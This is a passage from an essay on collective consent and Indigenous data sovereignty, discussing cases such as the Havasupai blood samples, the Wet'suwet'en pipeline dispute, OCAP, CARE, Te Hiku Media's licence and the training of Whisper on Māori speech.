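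| Artists | Unions, guilds and collecting societies | Consultation, or consent for members who have authorised it | Many artists belong to none of these |
| Patients with the same disease | Patient associations | Consultation | The association may depend on industry funding |
| Residents of a policed district | The city council | Consent by the council after it consults the district | The council may be buying the system, and most of its voters may live elsewhere |
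| Workers | A union, or a works council where the law provides one | Consent if law or contract gives that body the power, otherwise consultation | Many workplaces have neither |
| People grouped only by an algorithm | Nobody | No community consent | The members do not know they are in the group |

The scheme gives the least protection to the least organised groups, which may be the easiest to exploit. It rightly lets nobody consent for them, but a developer could mistakenly conclude that it owes them nothing. Rules that don't depend on consent, such as a ban on certain uses, matter more for these groups than for a people with a functioning council.

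A legitimate authority can also fail the people most at risk. If a city council buys facial recognition for use mainly in one poor district, the majority can approve a system whose errors it will rarely experience. Under the scheme, this would count as community consent, although the relevant community is arguably the district.

Groups without a formal authority can still have effective representatives. In the early 2000s, researchers planned to test an HIV-prevention drug on sex workers in Cambodia. A sex workers' union made demands on behalf of its members, including a request for insurance after the trial that became a sticking point. The Cambodian authorities cancelled the trial after a public controversy. Steel describes this as a failure of engagement, because the research team was pursuing the insurance issue but not publicly, and people left the meetings feeling stonewalled. Ignoring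 the union was a mistake even though it had no authority to consent for every sex worker in Cambodia.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known dispute between researchers and the Havasupai, a tribe in the Grand Canyon, shows what can go wrong even when a community has considerable formal authority. In 1989, members of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing among them. He recruited the geneticist Therese Markow, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* ("AI/AN" stands for American Indian and Alaska Native). Kabata (2024) reports in *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty* that the tribal council authorised research on diabetes in May 1990.

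The researchers took blood from Havasupai members between 1990 and 1994. Kabata reports about 100 people in June 1990 and about 130 later, while other accounts put the total near 400. The consent form said the samples were to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", a much broader purpose than the diabetes research that members said the researchers had described to them.

The researchers did not find the genetic link to diabetes they were looking for. They and others then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai member, learned of this in 2003 at a dissertation presentation at the university. Investigators later counted 23 publications based on the samples, 15 of them on subjects other than diabetes.

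In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, the legal scholar Hank Greely explains that the migration research was so upsetting because it traced the Havasupai's origins to Asia, while they hold that their ancestors came into being in the canyon. The tribe also found the work on inbreeding demeaning. These findings affected every member, including those who had given no blood.

Fifty-two participants sued, and the tribe filed a separate lawsuit. *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* (Mello and Wolf, 2010) reports that the university agreed in April 2010 to pay $700,000 to 41 members. The university also returned the remaining samples. Markow denied wrongdoing. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the tribe had its own right to refuse the later studies.

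The Havasupai case is often described as a failure of individual consent to protect a group, and that is largely right. Even if every participant had understood and accepted the broad consent form, they could not have consented for the rest of the tribe. Removing their names would not have solved this, because a sample labelled "Havasupai" still carries information about the tribe. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* describes the same risk of group harm in any collection that keeps its group labels. Speech data for AI usually need such labels, because developers have to know which language they are training on.

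But the Havasupai tribal council had also approved the diabetes study. The problem arose when others used the samples for something else without asking again. Collective consent would have protected the Havasupai only if it had been limited to a specific use, as a patient's consent to an operation is.

Researchers can also avoid a tribal council by recruiting members who live in cities. *A contextual integrity approach to genomic information* cites work by Tsosie and colleagues, who say that hospitals and universities have long done this by relying on individual consent, even though one person's genome can reveal things about a small community. A tribe's power to review research is fairly clear on its own land. It is less clear for members who live elsewhere, as *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* explains. Recordings that a member has posted online are even harder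 for a council to control.

### The argument over group consent in genetics

Geneticists and ethicists had argued about group consent before the Havasupai settlement. In the 1990s, the Human Genome Diversity Project proposed to collect DNA from 400 to 500 culturally distinct populations. Indigenous groups issued at least 30 declarations against it. The project's North American committee drafted an ethical protocol that required consent from the population as well as the individual, and Greely was one of its main defenders.

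The bioethicist Eric Juengst rejected the idea of group consent in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research* (1998). He argued that geneticists study breeding populations, whose boundaries they can find only by doing the research, so they cannot ask such a population for consent beforehand. He also argued that a breeding population has no moral standing as a group. Researchers could ask a tribe or nation instead, but in his view this would treat a social group as a biological one and encourage the belief that race is genetic.

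Juengst also thought that a group's refusal would often fail to protect it. A tribe may refuse to join a study while a related tribe, or its own members living elsewhere, take part. Researchers then publish findings about their shared ancestry, which also apply to the people who refused. He concluded that scientists should warn individual participants about risks to their groups and leave it to the participants to protect those groups.

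Morris Foster and Richard Sharp replied that community review has value even when it cannot work as a veto. Members may know about risks that outside scientists would miss. A geneticist might regard a migration study as harmless, for example, while a Havasupai reviewer would see that it contradicts the tribe's account of its origins. This argument convincingly defends consultation, but it only partly answers Juengst's point about refusals that cannot be enforced.

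Taiwan's law requires researchers to obtain group consent to study the island's Indigenous peoples and to publish the results, according to *Social and Communicative Functions of Informed Consent Forms*. In Australia, the people who drew up guidelines for genomic research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples could not agree on whether to expect collective or individual consent. *Ask the people* reports that the organisers left the question open.

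Juengst's objections are weaker for language data than for genes. A developer building a Māori speech recogniser knows which community it is dealing with before it starts, and a social group really does share a language. His point about related groups and absent members still applies, so a group's refusal protects the group only if the refusal also binds developers who get the data elsewhere.

### Groups whose members do not know they belong

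An insurer's software might raise premiums for people who shop late at night and own old phones, after finding that they make more claims. Those people never chose to be a group, and they don't know the software treats them as one. The group may also disappear when the insurer updates its data. No company could ask such a group for consent in advance, because the group doesn't exist until the company has analysed the data.

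Philosophers have asked whether such a group can have rights. In a 2014 essay on group privacy, Luciano Floridi compared individuals to sardines, each of which may think the net is after it when the fisherman wants the shoal. He argued that protecting people one at a time can miss the harm, because an analyst may need only the group's profile, not its members' identities. Brent Mittelstadt, in *From Individual to Group Privacy in Big Data Analytics* (2017), argued that people grouped by an algorithm share an interest in what others infer about the group and do to it.

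Sceptics can reply that every harm here falls on some individual, such as the person who pays the higher premium, and that a group that cannot meet or speak is an odd holder of a right. They may be correct about who suffers, but individual privacy law is still poorly suited to these harms. The insurer may have permission to use each customer's data, and the harm comes from comparing customers.

Even if these groups have privacy rights, they cannot exercise them by consenting, so somebody else would have to act for them, such as a regulator or a charity with the power to sue. Another approach is to limit what companies may do with the groupings. Sandra Wachter proposed in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that discrimination law should cover some of these groups, since people cannot change a characteristic that they do not know an algorithm is using.

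Disclosure can turn an algorithmic group into a real community. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for signs of welfare fraud in poor neighbourhoods. When residents in Rotterdam learned of it, they organised against it with the help of a trade union, and in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life. The residents had a shared neighbourhood to organise around, unlike an algorithmic group such as late-night shoppers with old phones.

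### Two sets of leaders among the Wet'suwet'en

When a community has two sets of recognised leaders, recognition alone does not settle who can consent for it. Coastal GasLink is a 670-kilometre gas pipeline in British Columbia that crosses Wet'suwet'en territory. Five of the six elected Wet'suwet'en councils signed agreements with the pipeline company, but the hereditary chiefs, who lead the clans and houses, refused consent.

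Both the elected councils and the hereditary chiefs had a claim to decide. The councils, set up under Canada's Indian Act, run schools, housing and other services on the reserves, and community members can vote them out. They wanted the jobs and income from the pipeline. The hereditary chiefs, whose system of government is much older, claim authority over about 22,000 square kilometres of traditional territory, most of it outside the reserves, where the pipeline runs. Hereditary chiefs had also brought *Delgamuukw* (1997), where the Supreme Court of Canada explained what Aboriginal title is. The court ordered a new trial on whether the Wet'suwet'en held title, but that trial never took place.

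In December 2019 a British Columbia judge ordered opponents to stop blocking work on the pipeline, observing that the Wet'suwet'en were deeply divided over it. Police enforced the order in early 2020, and supporters of the hereditary chiefs blocked railways across Canada in protest. That May, the federal and provincial governments signed a memorandum with the hereditary chiefs recognising that the houses hold Wet'suwet'en title under their own system of government. Elected chiefs objected that the governments had left them out. The memorandum did not stop the pipeline, which workers finished laying in 2023.

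The company had agreements with elected First Nations but lacked the consent of the hereditary chiefs, who were responsible for the territory. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights says that outsiders must not choose a people's representatives. That was not much help here, because waiting for the people to resolve the matter favors, in practice, those who oppose the project. Still, a mistaken delay is usually easier to undo than a mistaken decision to proceed, because a pipeline, like a trained model, is hard to reverse.

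Who can give consent depends on what the developer wants permission to do. An elected council may be the right body to approve software for a clinic it runs but have no authority over ceremonial songs that belong to a particular house, so a single signature from "the nation" may not cover both.

It was not clear that anyone spoke for all the San of southern Africa. In 2010, researchers published genetic data from four San elders in Namibia, who had agreed on video because they could not read or write. San organisations objected that nobody had asked for collective consent and that the word "Bushmen" was demeaning. The researchers replied that the participants had chosen that name themselves. Kabata notes that the South African San Council covers only one of the countries where San people live, and cites Botes's finding that San community members in South Africa make their own decisions without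 reference to the council. In the same research, Botes doubted that the elders had understood what they were agreeing to, so their individual consent may not have been sound either.

### Disagreement within a community

Members of a community disagree even when they all accept the same leaders. The Working Group says consent does not have to be unanimous. In many customary institutions, people argue openly and those who lose then support the decision. The members who stand to suffer most also get extra weight, even if they are a minority, and the others must address their concerns in ways those members find acceptable. This is fairer than a simple majority vote when a project harms one village and benefits ten. An AI tool that helps young speakers but imitates the voices of particular elders might call for the same approach.

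A community's decision can depend on who takes part in the discussion. The Working Group lists the exclusion of women, young people, LGBTI+ people, older people and people with disabilities as a common fault in consent processes. Outside governments have caused some of this exclusion. Canada's Indian Act, for example, barred women from voting for band councils until 1951.

Communities can also exclude people from membership. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), Julia Martinez challenged her pueblo's rule denying membership to the children of women who married outsiders, but not to the children of men who did. The US Supreme Court held that federal courts could not hear her claim against the pueblo. The decision protected the pueblo's self-government and left Martinez with nobody outside it to appeal to. The Expert Mechanism tries to avoid such results by saying that a people's decisions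 on consent must respect international human rights standards.

Companies and governments can exploit these disagreements. Three Wet'suwet'en women who held hereditary titles and favoured talks with Coastal GasLink formed a coalition funded by the company and the province. Other hereditary chiefs stripped them of their titles. There is some truth both in seeing the women as dissenters punished by male leaders and in seeing their coalition as the kind of parallel body that the Working Group warns companies against creating. Women also led much of the resistance to the pipeline, so the dispute was not simply between men and women.

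In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), the philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguished between rights that protect a group from outsiders and rights that restrict its own members. He defended many of the first kind and was suspicious of the second. Collective consent to AI can do both, since it can keep a developer out of a community's archive and also stop an elder from publishing her own memories.

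The distinction is less clear when the elder's stories are not hers alone. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* notes that in some communities a member has a duty to keep certain knowledge secret, even from other members. A reasonable compromise would let people share their own voices and experiences freely but require collective consent for restricted knowledge, or for any system presented as representing the whole language. Members would still disagree about which stories are personal and which are restricted.

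### Consent rules that communities write themselves

Many Indigenous peoples have responded to these problems by writing consent protocols, which set out who speaks for them, how they decide and what an outsider must do before asking. The Nuu-chah-nulth of British Columbia set up a research ethics committee after a scientist took 833 vials of blood for arthritis research and the samples were used in unrelated studies. In 2017, San organisations wrote a code of research ethics that requires community approval.

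A protocol can settle in advance much of what the Wet'suwet'en had to fight over in public. It can specify which institution decides about songs and which decides about clinic software, and it can require separate meetings for women or young people. It can also rule out some uses. The Working Group says companies should respect such a decision and not start a consultation. Written rules make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find out whom to ask.

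However, the people who write a protocol may give themselves the final say. The San code did not settle who could enforce it across several countries. Patients and artists could adopt similar rules through their associations, but those rules would cover only people who join. Groups with no leaders would need another way to choose who decides, such as selecting members at random.

A recognised representative's participation can also be used against the people it represents. The Supreme Court of Norway cited the Sámi Parliament's participation in support of a decision on reindeer herding, even though the parliament had not consented. The Expert Mechanism worries that such rulings will discourage Indigenous peoples from taking part. A protocol could state that attending a meeting is not consent and require the developer to record who disagreed and why.

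## How Indigenous peoples control data about themselves

A consent protocol only helps when an outsider asks for consent. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) points out that governments, universities and other institutions already hold most data about Indigenous peoples. Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that a people has authority over data about itself, no matter who holds them. Since the 1990s, Indigenous organisations have turned this claim into principles for data holders, and then into licences, labels, review boards and archives. The principles have little legal force of their own. The licences, labels and other tools work best where the people itself keeps the data, or where outsiders need its permission to get them.

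### OCAP and the importance of possession

OCAP, which stands for ownership, control, access and possession, is the oldest of the main sets of principles. It belongs to First Nations, the Indigenous peoples of Canada other than the Inuit and Métis. According to the First Nations Information Governance Centre's *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, the committee behind a national health survey drew it up in 1998 because no Western law or concept recognised a community's rights in its information. The centre, a non-profit, now looks after OCAP.

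Suppose a university holds interviews from a health study in a First Nation. OCAP would change its position in four ways:

- Ownership. The community owns the information collectively, much as a person owns her personal information.
- Control. The community may seek control of every stage of the research, from planning the study to managing the results.
- Access. The community can see the data wherever they are, and it decides who else may see them.
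- Possession. The community has physical control of the data.

The committee's first version was "OCA", and its members added possession soon afterwards. The centre describes possession as the way to assert and protect ownership. If the university has the only copy of the interviews, it can agree that the community owns them and still do as it likes with them, but if the community has the only copy, the university must ask the community before using them.

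Each First Nation may interpret the four OCAP principles in its own way, and many have passed privacy laws, set up research review committees or signed data-sharing agreements. But they treat the principles as a unit. A paper by the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2014) quotes Bonnie Healy as saying "we cannot pick and choose" among them.

The centre registered the OCAP logo and name as trademarks in 2014 and 2015, after finding that researchers were misrepresenting OCAP. It can therefore take legal action against someone who misuses the name, but not against someone who merely ignores the principles. Canada's research funding agencies require the researchers they support to engage with Indigenous communities. This gives universities a reason to take OCAP seriously, but not technology companies that don't want research grants.

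### The Māori principles

Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori Data Sovereignty Network, argues that Indigenous peoples' data should fall under the law of the nation the data came from. "Data sovereignty" usually means that data fall under the law of the country where they are stored. Under the network's view, a Māori recording on a server in Virginia would still be subject to Māori authority, although an American court would probably not recognize that authority.

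The network published six principles in October 2018, which the University of Auckland's *Māori data sovereignty* lists as authority, relationships, obligations, collective benefit, reciprocity and guardianship. They are more specific than OCAP about what a data holder must do. For example, a ministry with Māori school records should store them in New Zealand whenever possible, according to the text reproduced in *Respectful Handling of Data*, university course notes for BIOSCI738. It should also record where the data came from and why they were collected, help train Māori data specialists, and let Māori decide which data are open or restricted.

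The principles make free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) the basis for collecting and using all data from or about Māori. Where consent is less well defined, stronger governance should compensate. This is sensible for a large archive whose future uses nobody can list in advance, since a standing committee can judge each new use. The principles also cover conflicts within a group, such as when an elder wants to share stories that others want to keep private. They call for balancing individual and group rights and state that the group's rights will sometimes prevail, but they don't specify when.

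*Principles of Māori Algorithmic Sovereignty*, published by the research group Tikanga in Technology (2023), applies similar principles to algorithms. Te Kāhui Raraunga told the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples that in practice outsiders still control a large amount of Māori data, and that government agencies have made only limited use of a governance model Māori experts designed for them.

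### CARE, FAIR and open data

The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics) are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them in November 2018, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance released them in September 2019.

CARE was a response to FAIR, a set of rules that scientists published in 2016 to make research data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive of recorded stories would satisfy FAIR if each recording had a permanent identifier, a standard file format, a good description and clear terms of use, even if the storytellers had not agreed to any of this. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* objects that such rules ignore history and differences in power.

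To satisfy CARE as well, the archive would have to organise the recordings so that the storytellers' community could use and benefit from them. The community would set the rules for access and take part in decisions about the collection. The archive would help the community build its own data skills, and the community would judge possible harms and future uses by its own values.

An archive can follow both FAIR and CARE. FAIR doesn't require data to be public, so a FAIR catalogue could show that a recording exists and list whom to ask for permission. CARE conflicts instead with "open by default", the rule that governments should publish their data unless they have a good reason not to. Carroll and colleagues found that the Open Data Charter, which contains that rule, covered all four parts of FAIR but only one part of CARE, collective benefit. They also criticise American open-access policy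 for treating all data alike, whatever the conditions under which researchers collected them.

CARE has no equivalent of possession, so a museum can adopt it without giving anything back. This probably helps explain why large institutions have found it easy to endorse. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that CARE still needs mechanisms to put it into effect, and suggest that it could also guide the use of data about other minority groups and distinctive communities.

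### The UN study of 2025

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples combined many of these ideas in its 2025 study and the attached Advice No. 18, which recommends the CARE principles to governments and companies. The Mechanism treats the right to data, including the right to be counted, as part of self-determination. A people missing from the statistics will struggle to prove that its clinics are worse than other people's. Cameroon's most recent census, from 2005, had no figures by ethnic group, and Norway does not break down its statistics by Sámi identity, partly because it fears misuse.

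The study defines Indigenous data to include any data that could affect Indigenous peoples. The Expert Mechanism distinguishes data explicitly about Indigenous peoples, data that include them among others, and data that may affect them indirectly, but it doesn't say which rights apply to each kind.

Some definitions of Indigenous data are narrower. The Tertiary Education Commission's *The principles of Māori data sovereignty* reports that Te Mana Raraunga's definition covers information "about or from" Māori people, language, culture, resources or environments. *Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Indigenous Data Governance* (Kukutai, 2024), a paper for the seminar that informed the UN study, uses the phrase "about, from or connected to".

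A narrow definition, limited to data about Indigenous people, leaves out other data that can affect them. For example, a prison service might train risk-scoring software entirely on the records of non-Indigenous prisoners and then use it on Aboriginal prisoners. Errors in the software could keep them in prison longer, even though none of the training data are about Aboriginal people. It would be reasonable to let an Aboriginal nation inspect those records and challenge the software, but odd to let it forbid the collection of other people's records. So for data that merely "may affect" a people, a right to see and contest the data makes more sense than a right of consent.

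The experts say that anyone collecting data must respect free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) across all the rights of Indigenous peoples, and that the people should learn the purpose, methods and possible uses of a collection. They warn that digitising the locations of sacred sites can expose them to desecration. The study gives Colombia's 2018 census as an example of a consent process for data, but it sets out no procedure for refusing consent. It also recommends that governments, museums, archives and universities return Indigenous data they acquired in the past.

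The experts extend Indigenous sovereignty to algorithms and AI systems built on data. Their strongest example of harm is India's digitisation of land records, which did not involve AI. The system did not account for collective ownership, and Adivasi communities lost land as a result. In New Zealand, facial recognition systems in supermarkets have misidentified Māori. The experts want companies to respect free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) in AI work with Indigenous peoples, and governments to hold AI developers and users accountable for violating intellectual property rights. The second demand may do little for traditional stories, since copyright seldom protects centuries-old stories with no known author.

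The draft study *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, called for "strict regulations" requiring AI systems to recognise and accommodate Indigenous data. The final version dropped this. The study is not binding, and a draft resolution of the UN Human Rights Council (2025) only took note of it, which in diplomatic usage implies no endorsement.

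### Te Hiku Media's recordings and licence

Te Hiku Media belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It had decades of radio interviews with native speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it asked people to read Māori sentences aloud on a website, and groups competed for prizes. In ten days about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. Because Te Hiku already had the text of each sentence, nobody needed to transcribe the recordings before training.

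Te Hiku's first speech recogniser got about 86 per cent of words right, and a later version got 92 per cent. Another version, for speakers who switch between Māori and English, is about 82 per cent accurate.

Under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, Te Hiku is the data's guardian, not its owner. Anyone who wants to use the data has to ask, and the use should benefit Māori. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Te Hiku has refused companies' offers to buy the recordings. It does let others, mainly Indigenous radio stations, upload material to its language tools, so they can use the tools without receiving the training recordings.

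This arrangement relies on three kinds of control:

- Physical custody. Te Hiku keeps the recordings, so a company cannot simply download the collection. This protection doesn't depend on a court.
- Contract. Te Hiku can sue a user who accepts the licence and then breaks it. A ban on surveillance is fairly easy to apply, but a judge might struggle to decide whether a product benefits Māori.
- Copyright. Te Hiku may be able to act against someone who copies its recordings without a licence. Copyright does not cover the Māori language, though, and developers can scrape Māori speech from other websites.

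The licence also raises the question of who speaks for whom. The readers agreed to share their voices, and the five tribes have a say through Te Hiku. The recogniser also affects other tribes that speak Māori, but they had no vote on it. Te Hiku has a strong claim to decide how its own recordings are used, but it would have a much weaker claim to decide who may build Māori speech technology at all.

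Communities without an organisation like Te Hiku to hold their data may depend on an outsider's promise to protect it. In Brazil, IBM and the University of São Paulo have built writing tools with a Guarani Mbya school, for a language with about 6,000 speakers in the country. *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2024) says that the team does not release the data or models publicly, even to other AI researchers, and tests or deploys tools only with the community's express permission. This policy protects the language from the same uses as Te Hiku's custody does. But IBM and the university hold the data, so the protection lasts only as long as they keep to their policy or a contract obliges them to.

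### Labels on the Passamaquoddy recordings

In March 1890 the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes took a phonograph to Calais, Maine, and recorded Passamaquoddy songs and stories on wax cylinders. They are probably the first field recordings by an anthropologist. The cylinders went to the Library of Congress, which gave the tribe cassette copies in the 1980s, but much of the sound was too poor to follow. More recently the library made better digital copies, and Passamaquoddy speakers transcribed and translated what they could hear. In 2018 the library put some of the recordings online with Traditional Knowledge labels.

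A Traditional Knowledge label is an icon with a short text that tells users how a community wants them to treat an item. Local Contexts, an organisation that Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, designs the icons, and each community writes its own text. The Passamaquoddy chose three labels for a set of recordings. One explains how to credit the community, one says that the recordings are for education, and the third, *Ma yut monuwasiw*, means "this is not sold".

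The labels are notices of the tribe's wishes and give it no right to sue a visitor who downloads a song and sells it. Copyright offers little help because the tribe has no clear claim to it in recordings that Fewkes made. The library, not the tribe, has the power to restrict or remove the files. The tribe has firmer control over its own online archive, where it sets the rules for access.

Labels can still change what people do. The library's catalogue now contains Passamaquoddy titles and explanations in place of an outsider's guesses, and a music producer can no longer claim ignorance. Labels are less useful against software that collects files in bulk. A crawler may copy the sound without the label, and even if it copies both, someone has to program the training system to exclude labelled items. AI developers could easily do this, since a consistent label is simpler for software to recognise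 than a paragraph in a museum's terms of use.

Institutions can also mark items before contacting the community. Local Contexts provides separate notices for this, and Carroll and colleagues describe plans for similar ones at the Smithsonian Institution. In 2019 the Smithsonian adopted a rule that identifies sensitive digital material, including knowledge that belongs to a particular clan or that requires training to understand. Staff can restrict such material under the rule, which gives the Smithsonian a way to enforce its notices.

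### Review boards and archives under tribal law

The Navajo Nation, in the south-western United States, has had a research review board since 1996. Anyone who wants to study people on Navajo land needs the board's approval and the support of the local communities involved. The board also reviews results before publication, and the Nation claims ownership of the data. If the Havasupai had had such a board in 1990, the researchers would have needed its permission before using samples collected for diabetes research to study schizophrenia.

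These requirements are law. The Nation can exclude a researcher from its land, and a university's ethics board will usually insist on tribal approval before a project starts. But in *Montana v. United States* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that tribes generally have no civil authority over non-members, with two exceptions. The first covers people who enter a consensual relationship with the tribe or its members, such as a contract. The second covers conduct that threatens the tribe's political integrity, economic security, health or welfare. A researcher who signs an agreement with the Navajo probably falls under the first exception. If a company in Seattle copies Navajo recordings from a website without any agreement, the tribe would have to rely on the second, which courts interpret narrowly.

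A tribal repository adds physical custody to legal protection. The Native BioData Consortium, an Indigenous-led non-profit, keeps biological samples and data on the Cheyenne River Sioux reservation in South Dakota. In a repository like this, a scientist cannot simply pass samples to a colleague, as happened with the Havasupai's samples. For digital data, the repository can let researchers run an analysis on its own computers and take away only the results. The same approach could work for speech recordings if a developer were willing to train a model there and keep no copy of the recordings or the model.

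### What control costs science and small nations

Scientists share data so that others can check their results and build on them. IBM and the University of São Paulo keep their Guarani Mbya models private, which makes it hard for other researchers to test the quality of the translations. A few independent reviewers could still check the work under a confidentiality agreement, as happens with medical records.

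The loss of reuse is harder to avoid. A researcher who must spend a year seeking permission may choose another language, and the speakers may end up with worse tools. Some communities prefer the opposite risk, losing control of their data by sharing it openly. According to a United Nations article, speakers of Formosan languages, the Indigenous languages of Taiwan, contribute to Mozilla's Common Voice, whose main speech collection is free for anyone to use. The speakers gain or lose the most from either choice, which is a good reason to let them make it. That reason is weaker for data such as infectious disease records, where refusing to share could also harm a community's neighbours.

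Control is also expensive. A nation with 300 members needs secure storage, legal advice and people who understand machine learning, just as the Navajo Nation, with about 400,000 members, does. The UN study recommends that governments invest in these skills. Nations can also share an institution, as First Nations do with the First Nations Information Governance Centre, which runs surveys and handles requests for data. Sharing makes possession affordable, but each community then holds its data through a national organisation rather than directly.

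Nobody certifies that a project follows these principles, so outsiders can easily claim that theirs does. The centre warns that completing its OCAP course does not mean it endorses anyone's work. Azin and colleagues built software that searched 417 public documents for Inuit knowledge, and described their work as consistent with OCAP and CARE. They did far more than most developers, since Inuit partners helped to define the categories and the Nunavut Research Institute licensed the research. But they relied partly on the documents already being public, which would not amount to consent if a people owns its knowledge collectively. OCAP is also specific to First Nations, and the Inuit have their own research strategy, which the researchers followed too.

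### People who never signed

A licence's most serious weakness is that it is a contract, which binds only the people who agree to it. If a licensed user posts Te Hiku's recordings on a public website, Te Hiku can sue that user for breaking the licence, but it has no contract with the people who download them from the site. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada prohibits data mining, but someone extracted its data for AI, and the project had to demand that the data be deleted.

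Land rights don't have this problem, because they bind even people who have not signed a lease. Personal data protection works similarly in Europe, where a company that obtains someone's medical records has duties towards her even if it has never dealt with her. To give Indigenous data comparable protection, governments would have to make the community's conditions binding on everyone who obtains the data. They would need to define Indigenous data narrowly, since it would be unfair to penalise people for using data that they could not have known were Indigenous. A register of protected collections, or labels that software can read, would warn users.

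In May 2024, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization agreed on a treaty that would require patent applicants to disclose when an invention is based on genetic resources or on Indigenous knowledge associated with them. The requirement would apply even to a company that had never dealt with the people concerned, because the company needs a government to grant its patent. But the company would only have to name its source, not obtain consent, and a developer can train a language model on a people's stories without applying for a patent.

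## Asking a community before its data are used for training

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model. According to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023), the company had trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the Māori language. Indigenous experts objected that OpenAI had not sought consent. Neither American nor European law required the company to ask Māori as a people, and neither required it as of late 2026. Copyright law gives some owners of recordings a say in how they are used, but a community often owns none of the recordings of its own language. The closest international precedent, a fund that charges companies for using genetic data, has so far collected about $7,000.

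### From a radio interview to a training run

OpenAI has not published a list of the recordings that make up the 1,381 hours. Suppose one is an interview with an elderly Māori speaker that a local radio station broadcast in 1994. It would have passed through six steps, and somebody could have asked for consent at each one.

| Step | Who could ask | Whom they could ask | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
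| Recording | The interviewer | The speaker, and her tribe if she shares its knowledge | Recording, broadcasting and any other planned use |
| Archive | The archive that digitises the tape | The speaker or her family, and the tribe | Keeping a digital copy and letting others hear it |
| Web copy | Whoever uploads the file | The archive, the family and the tribe | Publishing it, and letting software copy it |
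| Crawl | The AI developer | The owner of the website | Copying the file for training |
| Filtered dataset | The AI developer | Institutions that represent the language's speakers | Including the language in the training set |
| Training run | The AI developer | The same institutions | Training a particular model, using it for stated purposes and releasing it |

Asking for consent is easiest during recording, when the interviewer and the speaker are in the same room. Recent speech projects do ask, but mostly individuals rather than communities. Contributors to *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a collection of speech in Kenyan languages, had to consent before they could use the recording app. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) asks contributors to agree explicitly to model training and open-source distribution. It also lets them revoke their consent, though this will achieve less once strangers have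 downloaded the data.

*Oral to Web* (2026) describes a project to record minority languages in Bangladesh, in which researchers held meetings at every site before recording. The paper lists these meetings under "community consent", but it describes them as explaining the project to community leaders, while the informed consent came from individual speakers and validators. The researchers then put the data on a public government website and left community control and the right to withdraw to "future phases", by which time developers may already have copied everything.

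Asking permission is harder for an archive, because a speaker who agreed to a broadcast in 1994 was hardly thinking of AI and may since have died. Te Hiku Media had digitised thousands of hours of songs, speeches and interviews by 2017, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*. About 20 Māori radio stations now upload their programmes to a shared archive, Whare Kōrero, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. An archive can prevent old consent from being applied to new purposes. RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, published conditions in a release about work with Te Hiku, one of which was that nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed.

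But such conditions do not bind outsiders. If the speaker's grandson posts the interview on a video site, he might ask his relatives first, but probably not about AI training. If a crawler then finds the video, the easiest person for the developer to ask is the site's owner, who may never have heard of the tribe.

The developer learns much more when it filters the data it has collected. According to OpenAI's paper on Whisper, the company gathered audio that had transcripts, used software to identify the languages, and removed duplicates and transcripts that were probably machine-generated. OpenAI then knew roughly how many hours of audio it had in each language.

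This makes filtering the best stage at which to apply a general consent rule. Until then, a developer can plausibly say that it does not know whose speech it holds. After filtering, the developer has a count for each language and has not yet started training. The counts contain mistakes. OpenAI found that its software had labelled a lot of English audio as Welsh, and the Māori total may have similar errors. But a developer can use even a rough count to identify which communities to approach.

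A developer that asks a community for consent still has to work out whose answer is final. Five tribes own the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media, and many other tribes speak the language. A University of Waikato report argues that any model using te reo Māori must be accountable to "Māori communities" in its design, governance and use. Several communities may disagree, with one tribe agreeing while another refuses. A developer could follow a tribe's decision about that tribe's own archive, but for unlabelled audio from across the web it would need the agreement of a body that most of the tribes accept.

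OpenAI also released Whisper for anyone to download, so consent to the release would have had to cover any use by anyone who downloaded it. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, criticised the release on behalf of Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language technology project. Willison (2023), a programmer, quoted the essay's main questions: where OpenAI got the data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to make a new work from the data and release that work openly. These questions are separate because someone who can grant access to a website may have no right to let others train a model on its contents.

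A community that objects to a model after its release has no obvious place to send its refusal. After OpenAI released Whisper, a user of the model-hosting site Hugging Face proposed that the company work with Māori and retrain the model without their language (mmitchell, in *Māori language governance & removal*). The first person to reply pointed out that the user had posted the request on the page of an English-only version.

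### What copyright law requires

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them with software, unless the right-holder opts out. A right-holder who does nothing has therefore allowed the copying. For material on the web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Universities and museums that copy works for scientific research can ignore opt-outs.

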